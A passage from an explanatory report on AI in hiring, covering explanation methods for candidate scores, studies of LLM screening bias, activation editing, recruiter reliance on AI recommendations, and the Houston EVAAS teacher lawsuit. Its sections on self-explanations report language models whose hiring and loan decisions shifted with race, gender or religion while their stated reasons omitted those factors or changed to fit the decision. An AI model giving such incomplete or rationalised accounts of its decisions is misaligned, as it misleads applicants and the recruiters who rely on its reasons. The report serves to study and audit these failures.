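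With the original formula, the reasons shown for Joanna's score depend on the baseline she is compared with. One vendor might use that same reference applicant, who scores 50. Another might use the average applicant, who has three years, two skills and a gap value of 0.4 (because 40% of applicants have a gap), and scores 24.

| | Joanna | Against the reference applicant | Against the average applicant |
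|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 4 years | −4 | +4 |
| Skills | 3 | 0 | +12 |
| Career gap | yes | −15 | −9 |
| Baseline score | | 50 | 24 |
| Joanna's score | 31 | 31 | 31 |

Both columns are correct, but experience counts against Joanna in the first and for her in the second. She might spend a year gaining experience because of the first column, or decide from the second that her experience was fine. She can therefore learn very little from a display of contributions that leaves out the baseline.

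Even with the baseline, attribution only describes how the model used the inputs it received, including any parsing errors in them. It cannot show that a career gap makes someone worse at payroll.

The values are also hard to calculate in practice. Three features give eight combinations to score, but twenty give more than a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of the combinations. A CV in free text isn't divided into features, so the software has to remove or replace words or whole concepts, and the results depend on how it does so.

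Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built a test of how well such methods work on text, with CV screening as one of three tasks. They specified a causal model of how an applicant's characteristics affect one another and had a language model write synthetic CVs from it. They could then change one characteristic, generate the matching CV and measure how much a screening model's prediction changed. They compared these changes with the estimates from attribution and other methods across five models and found substantial room for improvement in the methods. The best methods overall compared each text with similar texts in which the characteristic differed.

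### What would have changed the result

Counterfactuals don't require choosing a baseline, because they compare Joanna with the pass mark. She would have scored 46 without the gap, or 43 with one more skill. More experience alone would also have been enough, but she would have needed another two and a quarter years.

All of these statements are true, and the vendor chooses which to show. If it listed only changes that an applicant can make, which sounds sensible, Joanna would learn that she needs another skill but not about the gap, which lowered her score more than anything else under either baseline. If she took the time off to have a child or recover from an illness, she would most want to know about the gap, since it might support a discrimination complaint.

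A counterfactual also needs to state what stays fixed. Joanna would score 46 if her gap disappeared but her experience stayed at four years. If she had spent the year-long gap working in the same kind of job, she would have had five years' experience and scored 50. When Toker and colleagues change one characteristic, they also update the characteristics that depend on it.

Finally, a counterfactual does not guarantee the result of the next application. If Joanna learns the skill and reapplies, the employer may have raised the pass mark or the vendor may have changed the weights. Even if neither has changed, a score of 43 may not be enough if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers.

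### Why a language model's reasons may not match its score

Anyone who has the formula behind Joanna's score can check an explanation of the score against it. When a language model does the scoring, it generates both the score and the reasons as text, piece by piece. If the score comes first, the reasons cannot have helped produce it, and the model writes reasons that fit the CV and the score it has already given. Some vendors ask for the reasoning first, which is called chain of thought. The reasoning can then affect the score, but the model still processes the whole CV, including the applicant's name. The name can influence both the score and the choice of reasons without being mentioned in them.

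*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such self-explanations, argues that they are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. It adds that models can give coherent but misleading reasons because of bias, invention or a tendency to please the user.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. An explanation is incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not. In the paper's example, a model chooses between two applicants for a nursing job, a compassionate man of 54 and a woman of 26 who enjoys helping people. If sex or age influenced the choice, an explanation that mentioned only their personalities would be incomplete. In Joanna's case, the explanation "too little experience" would be incomplete because it omits the gap. "Missing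 skills" would be unsound if she is compared with the reference applicant, because skills took nothing off her score.

Comparing the reasons with the CV can show a recruiter whether they are accurate, but not whether they produced the score. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) reports an audit of whether language models' decisions and reasons agreed with the evidence in CVs, and states that such agreement does not establish whether an explanation reflects the model's internal computation. For example, "Joanna has only four years of experience" is true of her CV even if something else determined her score. The comparison is still worth making because it catches invented facts and parsing errors.

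### Changing a fact the model did not mention

The usual way to test whether an explanation is incomplete is to change something it leaves out, score the application again and see whether the score changes. Researchers have most often done this with the applicant's name.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs from information technology, varying the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. When the prompt was simple, instructions not to discriminate brought the differences in interview rates close to zero. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female applicants, despite the instructions.

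Karvonen and Marks then searched the models' stated reasons for any mention of race or gender, using keywords and a second language model, and found none. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, whose interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female applicants in one scenario. For 63 CVs, its decision changed with the race or gender signaled, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. Some of those 63 decisions could have changed by chance if the model's answers varied between runs, but chance would not explain a consistent gap of 10 to 11 points.

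That experiment tested factors the researchers had picked in advance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such factors. A language model read a small sample of applications and suggested characteristics that might affect the decisions. The system then created two versions of each CV, one with the characteristic and one without, and compared the decisions. It reported a hidden influence if the effect was statistically significant and the model making the decisions had cited the characteristic in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

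The researchers ran this test with seven models on 1,336 CVs for a software engineering job. Five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points and usually without giving this as a reason. One model also favoured Spanish speakers, although the job description didn't ask for any language. A loan application from the same study shows how the stated reasons can change to fit the decision. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the researchers changed a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one version it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and in the other it treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness.

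The models' explanations did include many other influences, such as how near the applicant lived and whether they had international experience. Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations often mentioned applicants' likely ethnicity. But mentioning a detail does not prove that it influenced the decision, and in the loan task Grok's explanations sometimes described such details as irrelevant.

The method used a language model to write the altered CVs, and the model may have changed more than it was supposed to, though a quality check removed 42% of the proposed characteristics. Across the hiring, loan and university admissions tasks, about a third of the reported effects had confidence intervals that included zero, so some may not be real. But the method found 85% of the secret biases that the researchers planted in a model.

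Other results suggest that the effect of a name depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Roy and colleagues found little or no effect in the four models they tested with synthetic CVs. Toker and colleagues found that some commercial models, including GPT-4o, responded very little to demographic changes. Karvonen and Marks, however, produced a bias in GPT-4o and other models by adding company details. A vendor therefore has to test its product with the prompts and employer settings in actual use rather than rely on a general result about the model.

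Telling a model to ignore a fact doesn't replace that test, because the model may still use the fact. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japanese companies, five models favoured women even when explicitly told to disregard names and gender. Deleting the name removed nearly all the effect. Deletion may work less well where other details reveal the same information. Karvonen and Marks found that open models preferred otherwise anonymous CVs that listed alumni groups of historically Black colleges.

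### Changing a fact the model did mention

A tester can check whether a stated reason is unsound by correcting the alleged fault and rescoring the candidate. If the tool's output lists a lawyer's lack of human rights experience as a fault, the tester adds that experience to her CV and sees whether the score rises.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) shows how many controls such a test needs. Its "candidates" are encyclopedia entries offered as possible answers to a question, not job applicants, and the models are small open ones. In one example, the question asked which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B ruled out an option because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010, the model switched to that option. Adding an irrelevant sentence about a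 Chilean football season in the same place did not change the model's choice.

In 25 of about 380 such cases with three models, the missing fact moved the choice to the edited option and the irrelevant sentence did not. The opposite happened in 7, and the two edits had the same outcome in the rest. The difference was statistically significant, which suggests that the stated reason mattered in some cases. But it was not significant with three other models, or with the original three when they had six options instead of four.

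The clearest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence to a profile. With six options, the model chose the edited profile more often when Rastogi had edited the one it had named as rejected than when he had edited one it had not mentioned. Almost any edit to a close runner-up may disturb the decision. A tester who did not also try an irrelevant sentence could easily mistake that effect for proof that the stated reason was real. Rastogi also found that the code for reading the models' answers had sometimes recorded a rejected option as the model's choice. Left uncorrected, this error would have produced six significant results instead of four.

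CVs present the same difficulty. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, gave language models CVs that described the same qualifications with different wording, structure and polish, and found that these differences alone could change the models' decisions. If a score rises after someone adds a sentence about human rights, the reason may be that the CV is now longer or better written.

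Privacy International found that scores also vary between runs, so a single higher score after an edit proves little. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against judging faithfulness from single runs because both the scores and the explanations vary. The tester has to score the original, the corrected version and a version with an irrelevant edit many times each, then compare the averages.

A test can also mislead if it records only decisions and not scores. With one more year of experience, Joanna would score 35 instead of 31 and still fail. A tester who recorded only pass or fail would wrongly conclude that experience played no part. Many of Rastogi's unchanged choices may have a similar explanation, since several factors can lead a model to reject an option even when its stated explanation includes only one.

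### Evidence that stated reasons carry information

The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short profiles from seven datasets. In one, the model had to predict from details such as age, department, pay and commute whether an employee would soon leave. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar profile, once without its explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

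gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped 2 to 4 percentage points more than explanations from another model that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some access to their own decision process, contrary to the position paper's doubts about introspection.

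In the same study, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. The rate was roughly 6% to 9% for the larger models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue straight ahead, and its explanation cited a preference for not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians, its answer was to swerve.

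These findings are compatible with the experiments on names. If a name changes the decision for 3 to 5 applicants in every 100, an explanation that omits the name can still predict the other decisions well. Mayne and colleagues found that errors in the income task were related more to education and occupation than to race or sex. They also say their measure is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. A vendor could use it to compare two versions of a product, but an applicant could not use it to find out whether the reasons in her rejection letter are the real ones. The profiles in the study were also much simpler than a CV.

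### Looking inside the model

Some researchers bypass the model's account of itself and examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Many concepts appear to correspond to directions in this space of numbers. Karvonen and Marks found a direction for race by averaging the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, then subtracting one average from the other. They did the same for gender. If *v* is an activation, *u* the direction (scaled to length 1) and *b* the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edited activation is

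v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The edit places every applicant at the same neutral point between the groups and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Applied throughout the model, it reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in four open models, and usually to below 1. It also worked when an applicant's college was the only clue to race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the models and by 3.7 points for the worst-affected model.

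An earlier method, described by Nguyen and Tan (2025) in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, was less successful. It cut bias by about half and worked poorly when the prompt changed, according to Karvonen and Marks. Nguyen and Tan also warn that someone with this kind of access could use it to manipulate decisions.

The results so far mainly concern correcting a model rather than explaining one applicant's score. An edit can show that a score changes when the race direction is neutralised, but it does not identify everything else that contributed to the score. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a vendor that rents a commercial model needs the supplier's help to apply it.

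Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, propose a tool called Causal Auditor. A reviewer would click on a stated reason, such as "limited leadership potential", and see the passages of the CV and the internal features behind it. She could then swap a feature between two matched CVs and see whether the assessment changed. The swap is essential because a model can detect an applicant's gender without using it in the decision. The researchers present the tool as speculative and have not built or tested it, and recruiters currently have no tested tool like it. The researchers also acknowledge that current methods can have side effects and that software for translating activations into words may produce made-up descriptions.

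### Scoring models that people can read

Joanna's formula needs no such investigation. Anyone can see that it subtracts 15 points for a career gap, recalculate her score and confirm that an explanation matches it. The same is true of other models designed to be readable, such as short formulas, points tables and small sets of rules. Their explanations are faithful because the explanation is the calculation itself. An employer can also spot a questionable rule, such as the deduction for a career gap, before anyone applies, and ask the vendor to justify or remove it.

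One objection to simple models is that they may be less accurate. A formula with three terms cannot account for two years in a demanding job being worth more than five in an easy one. How much this matters has to be tested for each job, and it depends on what "accurate" means. A model that closely reproduces past hiring decisions may be copying the recruiters' mistakes, and an employer never finds out how well the people it rejected would have performed. Vendors who defend a complex model as more accurate should at least compare it with a simple one on the same applicants.

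A more serious objection is that a formula can't work directly from the text of a CV. Something, often a language model, first has to turn Joanna's CV into four years, three skills and a gap. Concept bottleneck models, one of the approaches that Toker and colleagues discuss, work this way. One stage converts the input into concepts that people understand, and the next calculates the result from those concepts alone. Roy and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for hiring, in which the language model judges each qualification separately and explicit rules combine the judgments.

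The first stage of such a system is still opaque, and a name could still affect whether the model credits someone with a skill. But mistakes at this stage are easier to find. Joanna can see that the system counted three skills and point to a fourth in her CV, and the employer can correct the entry and recalculate her score as 43. She could not do that with a paragraph about her overall fit. However, the formula ignores anything its designers left out, so an unusual strength that would have impressed a recruiter doesn't count unless a person also reads her CV.

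## Experiments on how recruiters use AI recommendations

Employers have a recruiter review the tool's recommendations on the assumption that she will notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people CVs with and without a recommendation and comparing their decisions. People tend to rely on the recommendation, sometimes even when they say it is poor. How much harm this does depends on the task, and in one study of real vacancies, recruiters improved on the tool's list.

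### Choosing between equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. The participants came from an online panel and needed no background in recruiting. In each round they read a job description and five men's CVs, and had four minutes to pick three for interview. Two candidates were white, two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Names and memberships, such as a post in a Black student association, signalled race. The first four candidates had work histories that other people had rated as similar in quality. Participants who avoided the unqualified man therefore had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, and the researchers measured how often they chose two white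 candidates.

The first round had no recommendations. In the other three, which came in random order, the screen showed which candidates an AI supposedly recommended. One set was balanced. Another leaned moderately towards one group, by an amount based on tests of real language models. The most extreme set included both members of one group and nobody from the other.

For well-paid jobs, participants chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time, both without recommendations and with balanced ones. This rose to 75% when the AI's recommendations leaned moderately towards white candidates and to 90% when they leaned extremely towards them. It fell to 9% when the AI recommended only the non-white candidates. For low-paid jobs, the figure was 85% with the extreme lean towards white candidates and 14% with the extreme lean towards non-white candidates. The round without recommendations always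 came first, but practice or tiredness cannot explain why choices moved in opposite directions depending on whom the AI favoured.

These participants lost nothing by following the AI, because the four candidates were about equally good. Letting a recommendation break a tie is reasonable, and a recruiter who did so could defend every choice she made. The bias appears only when someone adds up the choices. The experiment does not show that people would advance a weak candidate on the tool's advice, since the AI never recommended the unqualified man. (Participants chose him anyway in 15% of rounds, which the researchers excluded as a sign of inattention.)

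After the task, participants rated the recommendations. Even those who called them poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones. Among those who said the recommendations had not been important, choices moved by 4% on average when an extreme bias matched American stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when it contradicted them. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason not to treat a recruiter's statement that she ignores the score as proof that she does. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites similar research in which experienced recruiters who had said they were sceptical of AI could still accept inconsistent recommendations.

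Press coverage has overstated the Washington result. The headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, calls the online participants recruiters and applies to biased recommendations in general a figure that comes from the most extreme condition.

### Why a better tool can mean less checking

An earlier study, by Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, offers an explanation for why people stop checking. In his model, a tool gives each applicant a signal *s* between 0 and 1, with higher values for applicants who look better. The share of good applicants is *p*, and *a* is the tool's precision, where 1 means the signal is worthless. After seeing the signal, the recruiter works out the probability that the applicant is good:

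P = p·s^(a−1) / [ p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1) ]

Reading the application properly takes the recruiter effort *C* and reveals the truth. She does it only if the tool leaves her unsure enough, with P between *C* and 1 − *C*.

Suppose half of all applicants are good, the effort of reading an application is set at 0.2, and one applicant has a signal of 0.7. With a precision of 2, P is 0.70, so the recruiter reads the application and decides correctly. With a precision of 4, P rises to 0.93, so she accepts the applicant unread and will be wrong about 7 times in 100. The decision on this applicant is worse with the more precise tool, although the recruiter acted sensibly both times. The model exaggerates the effect by assuming that a recruiter who reads an application is never wrong, which Dell'Acqua's own experiment shows is far from true.

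Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job. Recruiters saw the candidate's name and clicked buttons to reveal parts of the CV. They had to decide on mathematical ability alone, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters either no tool or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each. The results below cover the other 32. The figure for each tool is the average for unaided recruiters plus the tool's estimated effect.

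| | No tool | 75% tool | 85% tool | Near-perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The difference in time is the strongest support for the theory. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool. The evidence that they also made better decisions is weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. They did better only on a ten-point measure that also took account of how confident recruiters were, and that result was borderline. The data don't support a popular version of the finding, from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* and quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. They did slightly better, though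 not significantly so.

Recruiters with the 85% accurate tool made the right decision about 74% of the time, but would have been right about 85% of the time if they had followed every recommendation. Dell'Acqua does not report how many of the tool's errors they caught, but his averages allow a rough estimate. These recruiters followed about 74% of the recommendations, so in 100 applications the tool would be wrong 15 times and they would overrule it 26 times. To finish with 74 or 75 correct decisions, they must have overruled about 8 wrong recommendations, roughly half of the tool's errors, and about 18 right ones.

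The estimate is rough because the published averages may not fit together exactly. Recruiters followed 53% of the 75% tool's recommendations, which by the same calculation would mean they caught about 24 of its 25 errors per 100 applications. That is hard to believe of people who got 28 in 100 wrong unaided.

The benefit of each tool also seemed to depend on recruiters' experience. Those who reported considerable experience in the field gained about 3 points from the 75% tool, while the others gained almost nothing. With the near-perfect tool, the less experienced recruiters gained more, apparently because they deferred to it more. Dell'Acqua concludes that firms may sometimes do better with a less accurate tool. Acting on this conclusion in hiring would be risky, because a less accurate tool also misjudges applicants whose CVs nobody opens.

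### What HR managers understood from explanations

Vendors often add reasons to the score to help reviewers. The previous section discussed whether these are the real reasons for the score. Even if they are, a manager may misread them.

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested this with 410 HR managers in Germany. They rebuilt part of a real vendor's advertised dashboard, which ranks applicants and shows each one's grade and skill match. The top-ranked candidate had an A grade but a much lower skill match than the candidates below, and nothing on the screen explained why. Every manager assessed this plain version first, then saw one of three versions with explanations, assigned at random. One listed important features, one described what would have changed the result ("What if?"), and one listed the model's general ranking criteria.

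The managers rated how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful each screen was, and whether they could act on it. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose from 3.10 to 3.31 with important features, from 2.81 to 3.10 with "What if?" and from 2.85 to 3.11 with ranking criteria. The gains were statistically significant only among managers with medium or high AI literacy. The managers had assessed their own literacy by rating statements such as "I can describe the concept of explainable AI".

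To measure actual understanding, Kalff and Simbeck asked the managers to answer "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five statements about the screen, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". The table gives the average number of correct answers before and after the explanation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| AI literacy | Important features | What if? | Ranking criteria |
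|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.73 → 2.17* |
| Medium | 2.75 → 2.95 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.68 → 2.20* |
| High | 1.98 → 3.35* | 2.29 → 2.55 | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Random guessing would produce 1.67 correct answers, so the managers understood even the plain screen poorly. With ranking criteria, every group gave fewer correct answers but felt as well informed or better, so a vendor that judged the design by asking customers whether they liked it would have kept it.

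Scores clearly improved only among high-literacy managers who saw the important features. These managers started from an unusually low 1.98, below the other two high-literacy groups, so part of the gain may be a return to normal, but they also finished with the best score in the table. On the plain screen, managers who rated their AI literacy as high gave fewer correct answers than those who rated it as low, which Kalff and Simbeck read as a sign of overconfidence. Employers should therefore test reviewers' understanding rather than rely on their self-ratings.

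No group saw the plain dashboard twice, so some of the decline may come from answering the same kind of question again. The managers also did not choose any candidates, so the study cannot show whether misreading a dashboard leads to worse hiring.

### Recruiters who improved on the tool's list

The best evidence in favour of human involvement comes from recruiters doing their actual jobs. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people, usually 15 to 25 for each vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of 100 candidates recommended by an AI, which they can use or skip before doing their own search. The search results hide names, photos, ages and gender.

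Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. They inferred gender from first names where candidates had not stated it. If recruiters had contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. The actual ratio was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the AI's list and 0.85 for those who used the list and then searched.

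Recruiters decided when to use the list, partly based on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it looked. The gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may therefore be due to differences between the vacancies. The paper also reports the gap as 0.063, but its published averages differ by 0.041, so the claimed statistical significance is in doubt. A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters used the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, while the people recruiters picked from it had a ratio of 0.79. In the recruiters' own searches afterwards, the ratio was 0.88.

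Dell'Acqua's recruiters could only agree or disagree with a recommendation about the candidate they were assessing. Recruiters at Jobindex could also search for people the tool had missed, and the ratio was highest when they did. The ratio also rose from candidates they had seen, to those whose CVs they opened, to those they contacted, which fits Kaya and Bogers's view that more deliberation produces fairer lists. It is unclear how recruiters raised the ratio when gender was hidden from the search results. The ratio also does not show that they corrected errors, because it compares rates across the whole database without accounting for who was qualified for each job.

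### The comparison with unaided recruiters

Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that recruiters' unaided judgment is also flawed. Dell'Acqua's unaided recruiters, whose only task was to judge mathematical ability, were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. In an American experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), which Wilson and colleagues cite, CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Kaya and Bogers cite a study of an online recruitment platform where people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4% to 19% fewer contacts than others.

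Recruiters are also inconsistent for reasons unrelated to prejudice. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova, 2024) describes the attraction effect, which earlier studies found in recruiters. Someone undecided between two candidates may come to prefer the first after seeing a third who resembles the first but is clearly worse, even though the third reveals nothing new about the other two. A recruiter may therefore judge the same CV differently depending on what else is in the pile, much as the software in Privacy International's test scored one CV differently on different runs.

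On this evidence, an employer that removed the tool and changed nothing else could make decisions that are just as biased and less accurate. Wilson and colleagues' participants showed no significant racial preference without the AI, but they were choosing between closely matched CVs for imaginary jobs.

A vendor's tool can repeat the same mistake at every employer that buys it, whereas a prejudiced recruiter affects only the vacancies she handles. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4 million real applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. Because these algorithms always return the same result for the same application, the researchers could calculate how each applicant would have fared at every position. They found that applicants would have to apply widely to make sure that a person considered them.

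A reviewer probably helps only when she has information the tool lacks. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the tool predicted mathematics scores better than the recruiters did, so most of their disagreements with it did harm. But a recruiter who opens Marta's original CV can see six years of payroll work that the parser misdated, which the scoring model could not recover however accurate it was. None of these experiments planted this kind of error, though human reviewers seem best placed to catch it.

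### Changes to the screen

*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) lists how recommendations are displayed as one of the factors that shape how people use them. A vendor could ask the recruiter for her own judgment before revealing the score, show the CV passage behind each claim, leave out the score, or require a written reason for each decision. None of the experiments described here compared one of these designs with an ordinary scoring screen, so the case for them relies on related findings and reasoning.

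Having recruiters record their own judgment before they see the tool's score should limit anchoring. The Washington results are consistent with anchoring, because recommendations influenced people who dismissed them, but they are equally consistent with recruiters using recommendations to break ties. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to show recruiters the same CVs with the score appearing either before or after they made their own judgment. Whatever such an experiment found, recording judgments first would give the employer a record of how often recruiters and the tool disagree before either has influenced the other. However, recruiters would have to read every application.

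The nearest test of showing evidence beside each claim is the German screen that listed important features, which helped only one group. The earlier research reviewed by Wilson and colleagues is similarly mixed. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some studies, but the effect often depended on the type of explanation, and in one study they were more valuable when the task was difficult. A link to the CV might work better than a list of features because the recruiter can check the claim against it, but that is a guess.

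*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a process in which AI gathers evidence and people judge it. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters assessed all the interviews, along with the results of a standardised test, and made every hiring decision. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, contrary to what professional recruiters had predicted. The experiment shows that a firm can use AI on a large scale and leave the assessment to people. Because it did not include AI scoring, it cannot show that removing a score improves review.

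Other interventions have had modest results. In half of the task orders in the Washington experiment, participants took an implicit association test before seeing the CVs. This timed sorting task measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low status. The researchers report a 13% increase in choices that went against stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier study by Peng and colleagues (2019) in which people chose from AI-generated lists with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced gender bias in some occupations, but not in those where people had strong preferences.

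Another approach would be to train AI to concentrate on information that people are not already using, as a researcher interviewed by MIT IDE, a digital economy research group, suggests. The researcher reports that people fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. For example, a recruiter who is impressed by a candidate's degree may treat a high AI score as further evidence for the candidate, when the score is high because of the degree. The interview does not report a test of this approach in hiring.

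### From the experiment to thousands of applications

All the screening experiments presented every application to the participant. Real hiring often fails at this step, since managers may never open the low-scoring applications, as the ICO found. The experiments measure how well people judge the applications they read, so their results don't cover applications that managers never open.

The time recruiters spend on a real vacancy is just as hard to reproduce in an experiment. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked for one hour, with a bonus for accuracy. Those without AI spent 20 seconds on each application, a pace at which 10,000 applications would take about 56 hours. Those with the less accurate tool spent 10 seconds longer, which would add another 28 hours. Someone in her third week on the same vacancy might read less carefully, or more carefully because she has to work with whomever she hires.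 At Jobindex, recruiters are told to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods. The balance between women and men there varied from month to month, and Kaya and Bogers consider workload a plausible cause.

Dell'Acqua also told recruiters how accurate their tool was and corrected them during practice. Employers seldom know how accurate a tool is for their own vacancies, so their recruiters have little chance to learn when to trust it. Kaya and Bogers did find that the lists of recruiters who used the recommendations became more balanced over 27 months, and suggest that these recruiters may have learned the tool's weaknesses. But the AI's top candidates also became more balanced over that time without any retraining, so a change in the CV database may explain part of the improvement.

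## The Houston teachers who could not check their scores

People can also lose jobs they already have because of a vendor's score. In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District in Texas began appraising teachers partly on scores from EVAAS, a statistical system owned by the software company SAS. Several teachers and their union sued the district in 2014. In May 2017, magistrate judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled in his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* that one of their four constitutional claims could go to trial. Houston had ended its contract with SAS the year before. Like Marta, the teachers faced a calculation that only the vendor could inspect.

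### From test results to dismissals

A value-added score estimates how much a teacher contributed to her students' progress. EVAAS compared the average growth in her students' test scores with the statewide average for the same grade or course. A teacher whose students improved less than average got a negative score. Houston ISD's *EVAAS Value-Added System* (2014), a defence of the system written for staff, gives the general range of scores as −15 to 15.

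A class can do well or badly by luck, especially a small one, so each score came with a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. In Houston this ranged from 1 to 4. Dividing one by the other gave the number that determined a teacher's rating:

Teacher Gain Index = value-added score / standard error

A teacher with a score of −6 and a standard error of 2.5 had an index of −2.4. An index of 2 or more meant "well above", from 1 up to 2 "above", from −1 up to 1 "no detectable difference", from −2 up to −1 "below", and under −2 "well below".

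Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal at first and 30% in 2014–15. The district measured it with EVAAS wherever it had enough test data. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason for not renewing a contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15% of "ineffective" teachers, a group it defined by EVAAS score. Over the next few years it reported that a fifth to a quarter of these teachers left each year. The union's president identified 12 members whose permanent contracts the district had moved to end because of low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or accepted reassignment before a formal hearing. Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, claims that Houston dismissed 221 teachers over their scores in a single year, but that number does not appear in the ruling.

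The district told its staff that EVAAS was never the sole reason for not renewing a contract. A later version of this defence, Battelle for Kids' *EVAAS "Myth Busters"*, adds that value-added data made up at most 20% of a teacher's appraisal in 2015. Even if both statements are true, a score with a small weight in the appraisal can still decide who loses her job if the employer uses it to choose whom to remove.

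### What each side could see

Teachers received general descriptions of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of the students linked to them, with the percentage of instruction each teacher was responsible for. They could look up some past results of recent students, but could not see the results of all the other students in the comparison, or SAS's equations and code.

The district had the finished scores, but it did not have the code either. It admitted that it had never checked the scores or paid anyone else to check them. When the union requested the underlying material through the lawsuit and under public records law, the district refused, saying that the material was a trade secret and not in its possession.

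One of the teachers' two experts, the Berkeley economist Jesse Rothstein, got further. NEPC's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses' Findings about the EVAAS*, a post by the other expert, Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, describes his access. After negotiating with SAS for many months over a strict protective order, Rothstein could view the program code on a laptop in the San Francisco office of SAS's lawyer. He still could not reproduce the scores, and said the district's information about the model was "far from sufficient".

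The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), which draws on a workshop with the teachers' lead lawyer, reports that the teachers' expert, Rothstein, found the system uninterpretable. His failure does not prove that it was, because SAS let him work only under what the institute itself calls extreme constraints. A specialist with the code, all the data and his own computer might have succeeded. But no teacher facing dismissal had even as much access as Rothstein.

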